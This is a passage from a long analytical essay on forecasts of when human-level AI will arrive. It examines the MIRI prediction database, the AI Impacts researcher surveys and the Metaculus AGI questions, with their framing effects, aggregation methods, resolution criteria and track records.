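Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the overall conclusion still holds, because experts still disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise is unaffected. The 2014 paper also describes a case that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, were wildly wrong, though by any reasonable standard they should have been better forecasters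 than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1960s and was largely right. This is only one case, and Armstrong and his colleagues chose it because it was famous.

### Who got into the database

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, which cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results that the database had counted as one person's prediction. It also added some missing predictions. The median under Armstrong's rules stayed at 2030.

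For some questions, the database recorded one answer and left out the others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor about the Turing test, where the database included Kurzweil's side but not Kapor's. In another case, people had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and the database recorded only the first answer as a prediction.

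Even a careful collector can only record what people publish, and somebody with a startling date has more reason to publish it. To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared the statements with seven sets of survey answers from roughly similar people. Three of the surveys had later medians, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One was two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts put the typical gap at under a decade. This is a rough estimate, because the groups matched only loosely and one series of interviews counted as both statements and surveys. (AI Impacts went on to run much larger surveys of researchers.)

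The database has six predictions from before 1980, and all of them put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait for the whole collection. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. But a 1972 survey, reported in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of early AI forecasts, suggests that many researchers at the time were less optimistic. It asked British and American computer scientists in or close to the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most early AI publications gave no date, and Muehlhauser thinks the sceptics may have had less motive to write one down.

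Muehlhauser had helped commission the database, but he warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. About 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. Collectors who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

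### Failed predictions and dates that have passed

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala graphed the number of years between when each of these was made and when it said AI would arrive. The graph had the same shape as the one for the other predictions, so they inferred that recent predictors may well be making the same mistakes.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failed predictions were for about 17 years ahead on average, compared with 20 for the full set, because short predictions fail first. So if the failed predictions look just like the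 full set, recent predictors have probably been giving shorter timelines than earlier predictors did, and the two groups are less alike than they seem.

Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead, though most of them were made less than twenty years apart. This could mean that people choose a comfortable distance and ignore the evidence, but it could also reflect a sensible view. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year will put the median about 23 years away every year until it arrives.

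Many of the early dates have passed. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and transforming science. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not appear before 2000, and in 1970 he expected one in 1994, give or take ten years. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 1988 forecast by Moravec for 2010. In 2011 John Storrs Hall predicted that within a decade AI would be replacing scientists and others in thinking professions, which had not happened by 2021.

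One famous failed prediction may never have been made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach, who is also in the database, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found clear errors elsewhere in the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also noted that the database's compilers had often worked without the original sources.

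The 18 predictions from before 2000 in the cleaned data had a median of 2024, so about half of their dates have passed, and few people would say that human-level AI existed by then. Most of the predictions made from 2000 on are still open, so it is too early to score the whole database. In 2015, Grace described a median in the 2030s as "kind of alarmingly soon" in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, but as of late 2026 it no longer looks especially early.

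## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

The MIRI database could only contain dates that somebody had chosen to publish. Survey organisers choose whom to ask and can put the same questions to everyone, including people who would never have published a forecast. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest series of such surveys, run by AI Impacts, the project that cleaned the MIRI data. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

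In the most quoted result, from 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. The answers to these two very similar questions are almost seventy years apart, so the forecasts depend heavily on how AI Impacts words its questions and combines the answers.

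### Who takes part

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at a leading venue, regardless of their reputation. For the first two surveys, it contacted people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted about 20,000 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. The other surveys were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 1,580 in 2024.

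The response rate in 2023 was 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team tried to raise it by announcing the survey in advance, sending many reminders and paying people about $50 each. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people's views about AI risk would be less likely to affect whether they took part. The team also tested the questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant.

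The survey takes about fifteen minutes, which is too short for anyone to answer everything, so most questions go to a random fraction of the respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 the one about all occupations. Each person also estimated dates for four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, which gave about 250 estimates per task. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, though some critics took the smaller numbers to mean that people were skipping questions.

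### Two wordings and two targets

AI Impacts' first target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

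AI Impacts also asked for the dates in two ways. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the chance within 10, 20, and 40 or 50 years. Each person kept the same format throughout the survey.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, gives the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

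| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People who had to name a year typically gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years. People who had to name a probability typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and an even chance within 40. AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and found the same twofold gap, with an even chance within 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. The format also affected answers to narrower questions. When asked about machines replacing retail salespeople, people who named a probability gave a median of 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those who named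 a year expected an even chance sooner than that.

Asking about fixed years has produced later dates than asking about fixed probabilities in every survey that Grace and colleagues describe. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. That is reasonable, but it means the headline date of 2047 lies between the quite different average answers of two groups.

The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still. For the next 20 years, the median chance was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say that they do not know its cause. They suggest several possibilities:

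- Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
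- Some people may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

Disruption seems unlikely to explain much of it, since respondents would have to think a disaster for science very likely. Thinking about specific jobs is a more plausible explanation. When respondents named an occupation that would be automated late, the largest number, 91, chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own.

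The answers about HLMI don't fit well with the answers about single tasks. In 2023 the combined forecast put HLMI 24 years away, but AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics 27 years away.

### From three numbers to a headline date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts turns these into a single date in four steps.

1. It treats the three pairs as points on a curve showing the probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years. The curve starts at zero and can only rise.
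2. It fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, determine the whole curve *F*(*t*). A computer looks for the values that minimise the sum of (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))² over the three points, where *pᵢ* is the probability that goes with year *tᵢ*.
3. For every future year, it averages the probabilities on all the respondents' curves, which produces one combined curve.
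4. It finds the year in which the combined curve crosses 50%.

If a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the three HLMI probabilities, the same as the medians in the table, a gamma curve can come within about a percentage point of all three. But the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points, and some fits are poor. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This can happen because the fit minimises squared gaps in probability. The gap between 90% and 99.98% therefore counts about the same as one between 50% and 60%, even though the first is a far bigger change in the odds.

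Averaging the years directly doesn't work because a few people entered enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

If slightly more than a fifth of respondents think an event has almost no chance of happening by some year, the average probability for that year can't reach 80%, however confident everyone else is. This is why the combined curve for full automation, which averages respondents' probabilities, doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

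### How much the analysis changes the answer

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data, replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points and taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, because he regards them as two framings of one question. The table compares his curve with those from the original method.

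| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts an even chance of full automation in 2110, a few years earlier than the published 2116.)

The choice of curve makes little difference, probably because most of the individual fits were acceptable, though some were bad. Using the median instead of the mean matters more at the ends than in the middle. Suppose three people give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance by a certain year. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. One confident person can raise the mean a lot in the early years, and one doubter can hold it down in the later ones, so taking the median makes the combined forecast look more certain. Adamczewski has very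 little confidence that this is an improvement. The main alternative he considered for pooling the probabilities failed because so many respondents had probabilities at or near 0% or 100%.

Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the two questions, rather than from Adamczewski's statistical method. When he used that method on each question separately, the years for a 50% chance hardly changed. Most people report only the HLMI date, which implicitly treats the answers about occupations as irrelevant. Of 20 articles citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the date for full automation.

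Whether to merge the two sets of answers is debatable. They can't easily both be right, and few people may hold the compromise view of 2073. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here. But AI Impacts already merges answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so it can't object to combining framings in general.

He also recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many give a probability near zero and many others are nearly certain, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's view. The researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are, as only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

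### How the dates have moved

The wording of the main questions has stayed almost the same since 2016, so changes between surveys may be more informative than any single date. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but they altered many of the questions, so their results are hard to compare. The table gives the years for a 50% chance in the first three surveys. The 2016 survey's date for full automation comes from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction market page that quotes an appendix by AI Impacts.

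| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in about one year. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change is too large to be an effect of the wording, since even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 37 years from 2022. Adding new conferences also didn't seem to make a notable difference.

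Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. If respondents based their HLMI dates on their expectations about particular abilities, the two would probably have moved more closely together. It seems more likely that they relied on a general impression of how fast AI is progressing, and that this impression changed sharply in 2023.

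In 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

### Task forecasts that have come due, or come true

The task questions should be easier to check than the HLMI question, but some are hard to settle because of how AI Impacts defined "feasible". A task counts as feasible if a lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. A task that no AI has done may therefore still be feasible, because perhaps no lab has tried. AI Impacts also kept every task from the 2016 list in the later surveys, whether or not it thought AI had already achieved it.

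The forecasts below come from the 2016 survey, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and from the 2023 survey. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gives the forecast waits as about four years for the song and about seven for the best-seller.

| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | Achieved by then for widely used languages |
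| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved about three years early |
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Achieved early, by coding agents |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 | Achieved early, by coding agents |
| Write a song that passes for a particular artist's new one | 2023 | About 2027 | Arguable, since it depends on who is listening |
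| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2023 | About 2030 | Open |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | About 2040 | Open |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | About 2042 | Arguable, since it depends on "high-quality" |

AI achieved three of these tasks clearly ahead of the median date, and no task has clearly arrived late. But nearly all of the dates are still in the future, so this assessment is early, and two tasks arriving a couple of years before 2028 is consistent with the medians being good overall.

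*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the 2024 respondents' median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, nearly three decades earlier.

The revisions are informative even for questions that are still open. In 2016 the researchers expected an AI-written best-seller in 2049. In 2023 they expected it around 2030, almost two decades earlier.

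### Objections and replies

Grace and colleagues themselves raise the most basic objection, that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack general forecasting skill. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up is already relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good argument for running the survey, but it gives planners no reason to rely on the 2047 forecast in particular, and the FAQ also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

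AI Impacts found framing effects because it asks important questions in several versions and reports the differences. Surveys that use only one wording have the same problem, but their readers can't see it. The effects can also be much larger than a factor of two. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a different survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events like being struck by lightning.

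The argument about non-response has also mostly concerned extinction. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the survey. Another commenter thought non-response would change the results much only if worried researchers were two or three times as likely to respond, which seemed implausible for a survey about "progress in AI".

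AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate in several ways. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent survey of AI researchers on a similar scale got 4%. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the later questions. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could belong to the AI safety community. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or something similar, 5%, as the whole group.

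That last check is a strong test of the extinction answers, but it doesn't test the dates. The sample could represent researchers' fears well and still be skewed towards people who expect AI early or late. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may over-represent people optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early.

AI Impacts infers that an unbiased sample would have given a somewhat earlier date for HLMI, because people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest and were only 84% as likely as the average invited researcher to take part. Senior researchers were also under-represented, with those who had more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely to respond, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

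AI Impacts only invites people who publish, which may create another gap that a response rate can't measure. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. If company researchers publish less, fewer of them would be invited, and the survey would miss some of the people with the shortest timelines.

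## The AGI questions on Metaculus

People can change their forecasts on Metaculus on any day, whereas AI Impacts' first two surveys were six years apart. Two of the site's questions are its best-known AGI forecasts. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a system would pass four fairly modest tests. (Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus.) Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked about a stronger system that can also build a model car.

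Journalists often quote the resulting dates, and some dashboards combine them with other forecasts into one AGI date. Neither question had resolved in the newest snapshots, from the second half of 2026, partly because the written conditions include tests that nobody runs.

### From 1,800 curves to one date

Anyone can sign up and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and sometimes cash prizes, without staking money. By the second half of 2026 about 1,800 people had forecast on the weaker question and 1,900 on the stronger one.

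On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over future dates by combining up to five bell-shaped curves. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and orders these forecasts from oldest to newest. It gives the *n*th forecast a weight proportional to e^√*n*, averages the curves using those weights, and reports the date by which the averaged curve gives a 50% probability. Metaculus describes the result as a median weighted by recency, and hides it for a while when a question opens so that the first entries don't influence later forecasters.

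These weights fall off quickly. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 forecasts hold about half the weight and the newest 200 hold about 92%. Because old forecasts count for so little, the community forecast can respond to news. But the date can also move because different people visited the page, even if nobody changed their mind.

Metaculus leaves bots out by default. That made little difference when bots were poor forecasters, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, including those in the Metaculus Cup. Nobody knows yet how well this carries over to unusual questions, and questions about the arrival of AGI are very unusual.

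### What counts as weakly general AI

The weaker question requires one system that can do all of the following, each of which a typical college-educated person should find easy.

| Condition | Has AI met it by late 2026? | Has anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably | Only something similar |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Yes | Yes |
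| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, yes; the data limit, probably not | Not with the data limit |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No general system has shown it | Only with specialised programs |

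The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that stopped after 2019. Its silver medal, which nobody won, was for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. The closest substitute is a March 2025 test at UC San Diego. Johnson, who writes for the university, reports that people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Those conversations lasted five minutes, so a strict judge could still say that no AI has passed "reliably".

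Winograd schemas test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Language models now solve these easily.

The condition about the SAT, the American college entrance exam, is stranger. It requires a 75th-percentile score, which was 600 in 2016, from a model that has seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, but developers train their models on much of the web, where SAT papers are easy to find, so nearly all leading models have probably seen ten or more. Read strictly, the condition might require a lab to train a new model on filtered data just to settle a forecasting question.

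*Montezuma's Revenge*, released in 1984, is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because players must make a long series of correct moves before they score anything. In 2018, researchers at Uber built a program that could explore the whole first level, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't do anything else. In February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted that AI had met the other three conditions but not the game, according to Blockchain News. So on a lenient reading of the SAT rule, the question is mostly about when somebody will get a general-purpose model to learn the game, which AI companies have little reason to attempt.

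Forecasters have also found progress on Montezuma's Revenge hard to predict. An older question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. A harder one, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (Metaculus), is about learning the game in under half an hour. Its median was July 2025 in December 2024 and had moved to April 2026 by November 2025. Both times, forecasters as a group had put at least a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Many of them may not have updated their forecasts, or some may have thought that an AI could already do it and that someone would confirm this later. It is hard to tell which when nobody runs the test.

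### What counts as general AI

The stronger question has four different conditions, which at least some humans must be able to meet.

| Condition | Has AI met it by late 2026? | Has anyone run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the computer | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No public demonstration | Apparently not |
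| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with a single answer to each | Probably | No well-known result settles it |

The coding condition has the opposite problem from the video game condition. Labs moved on to harder programming tests years ago and have little reason to go back to an old one they expect their models to do well on.

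Assembling the model Ferrari is probably the hardest condition. In the closest work, *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of different robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Assembling a detailed kit from small parts is a different kind of task. One successful demonstration would be enough, but a lab would have to decide that it was worth the effort.

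Metaculus also changed the exam condition while the question was open. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money site, preserves an earlier wording that also required the system to score at least 75% in every subject. That rule is missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026. Removing it was probably sensible, because some answers in the MMLU key are wrong and a system could fail a subject by answering correctly. But people who forecast under the old wording were predicting a harder achievement than those who forecast after the change.

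Both questions require a single "unified" system that can, for instance, explain how it reached an exam answer, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a set of specialised programs combined just for these tasks. The distinction was fairly clear in 2020. Today a language model could write a small game-playing program, train it and then describe how the game went, and it is unclear from the 2020 wording whether that would count as one system or two.

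People also disagree about whether the conditions are too easy or too hard. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the stronger question won't deserve to be called AGI. But Johnson describes four UC San Diego scholars who concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards, which don't include assembling a model car.

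### Who would decide

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators can resolve a question. The stronger question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first:

1. Someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions.
2. The developers make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can meet them.
3. A committee decides by majority vote. Its members are Barnett and two AI experts whom he chooses "in good faith".

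The second route gives a lot of influence to companies with a product to sell. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is different from saying that OpenAI had measured AGI and that Astra had passed. Brockman's statement didn't address the question's conditions, such as those on APPS problems and model cars, so it shouldn't count. If a company did say that its model met each condition, the administrators would have to decide whether to believe it.

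The committee makes it possible to settle a question even if nobody runs the tests, since its three members could agree that a system would obviously pass. But forecasters then have to predict the judgement of Barnett and two people he hasn't named. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a later project, also settles some questions by panel vote. The committee might not exist when it is needed, because as of October 2025 the stronger question was due to close in December 2199 and the weaker one on 1 January 2200. Metaculus does allow itself to replace missing members of its Resolution Councils, which it appoints to settle especially important questions.

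The stronger question will resolve to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the decision comes much later. For example, a committee could decide in 2029 that a model from 2026 had qualified. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put some probability on dates in the past.

The questions might also never get an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish the facts, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. It scores nobody in either case. Suppose that in 2031 a system does most office work better than people, but its training data contained hundreds of SAT exams and nobody has asked it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The administrators could overlook the missing conditions, wait for someone to test them, or annul the weaker question after more than a decade of forecasts. Metaculus generally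 favours a reasonable reading of the written text, and tries to find an equivalent when a source becomes defunct. That helps with the Loebner Prize, but not much with the limit on training data.

Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The problem with these two questions seems less deliberate. In 2020, their conditions were a reasonable guess at what would be hard for AI. Language models then got very good at the exams, while the labs took little interest in the game and the toy car.

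### How the dates have moved

The table gives the medians on various days, with the dates for a 25% and a 75% chance in brackets where they are available.

| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – May 2030) | |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 – March 2031) | October 2033 |
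| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

The median forecast for the weaker question had already moved a long way before 2025. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. The Metaculus median was even earlier, 18 October 2025, when a trader opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* That date passed without a resolution. One miss is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are, and the median in Metaculus'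 *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had already moved to April 2027 by September 2025.

In February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved three and a half years later, and it stayed near 2033 through June 2026. In the newest snapshot it was November 2030, more than two years earlier, a change that took at most about four months.

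Some of the smaller movements are probably noise. In the second half of October 2025, the median for general AI moved four months earlier while the median for weakly general AI moved two months later. The March 2026 copy of Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a median seven months earlier than the one from just over two weeks before. No obvious news justifies either change, but a couple of hundred recent forecasts carry nearly all the weight, so the medians can move this much without any. Several months of medians are a better guide to what the community thinks than today's alone.

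In the newest snapshot, the middle half of the probability for general AI spans eight years, from 2028 to 2036. The 75% date moved from 2045 in October 2025 to 2036 about a year later, so the forecasters now think a long wait is much less likely.

It is less clear what event forecasters have in mind. Someone who answers the title, "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised?", and someone who answers the fine print could reasonably give dates many years apart. Metaculus lets users list factors that might change a forecast and vote on them. In October 2025, the top factors for the weaker question included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centers to the grid, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which got 22 votes. None of them concerned the video game. In early 2026, the leading factors for the stronger question included regulation, funding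 and the same war, and none involved robots.

A companion question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the latest median is 28. Under the literal wording, that period could start when a model finishes *Montezuma's Revenge*, though few of the 357 people who answered can have meant that.

Some people do read the conditions. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the game and the single-system rule. The weaker question's median also moved 14 months later between September 2025 and June 2026, which would make sense if forecasters were noticing that no lab was working on the game. But the stronger forecast had also moved later during 2025, so a general change of mood could explain part of the shift. The community forecast most likely mixes answers to the title with answers to the fine print, in proportions that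 nobody has measured. For anyone using these dates, the gap between the two seems to me a bigger problem than the noise.

### The record on settled AI questions

Many smaller AI questions on Metaculus have resolved. Metaculus (2023) analyzed them in May 2023 in response to a claim that its record on yes-or-no AI questions was "near chance". It scored forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions whose answer was a number or a date, with lower scores being better.

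| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to whole curves. A forecaster's curve implies a probability that the event happens by each possible cut-off date, and CRPS is the average of the Brier scores for those probabilities across the range of the question. The baseline treats every date or number in the range as equally likely. The "Metaculus Prediction" was an aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

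The "near chance" claim relied on a score of 0.237 from a small subset of the questions, and Metaculus is right that 0.207 is better. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each question came true with exactly the probability the community gave it. Even with this perfect calibration, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The questions were hard, so a mediocre score doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad.

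The baselines are rather easy for the community to beat, though. If 29% of the 64 questions had resolved Yes, a person who said 29% every time would have matched the community. For date questions, a flat forecast is easy to beat when the range is long. On a question running from 2020 to 2199, naming a single year and missing by a decade gives a CRPS of about 0.056, much better than the community's average, yet a decade is a large error for a question about AGI. A reader also asked for the data and code so that others could check the analysis, given Metaculus' obvious conflict of interest. Its researcher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code.

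Metaculus cautions that a good record across these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The set included questions about funding, legislation, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. Forecasting those well might help someone predict when AGI will arrive, but Metaculus acknowledges that it might not be enough.

Date questions are the closest to the AGI forecasts. An older analysis, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 of them, of which only seven had resolved. Six resolved earlier than the community expected, five of them before the date by which it had given a 25% chance of resolution. This is weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress, because most of the 41 questions had long horizons and were still open. To allow for that, the analysis also counted how many questions the community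 had expected to resolve by then. Of the four questions given a chance between 25% and 50%, one had resolved, which is about what would be expected from a well-calibrated crowd.

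## Dashboards that combine several forecasts into one AGI date

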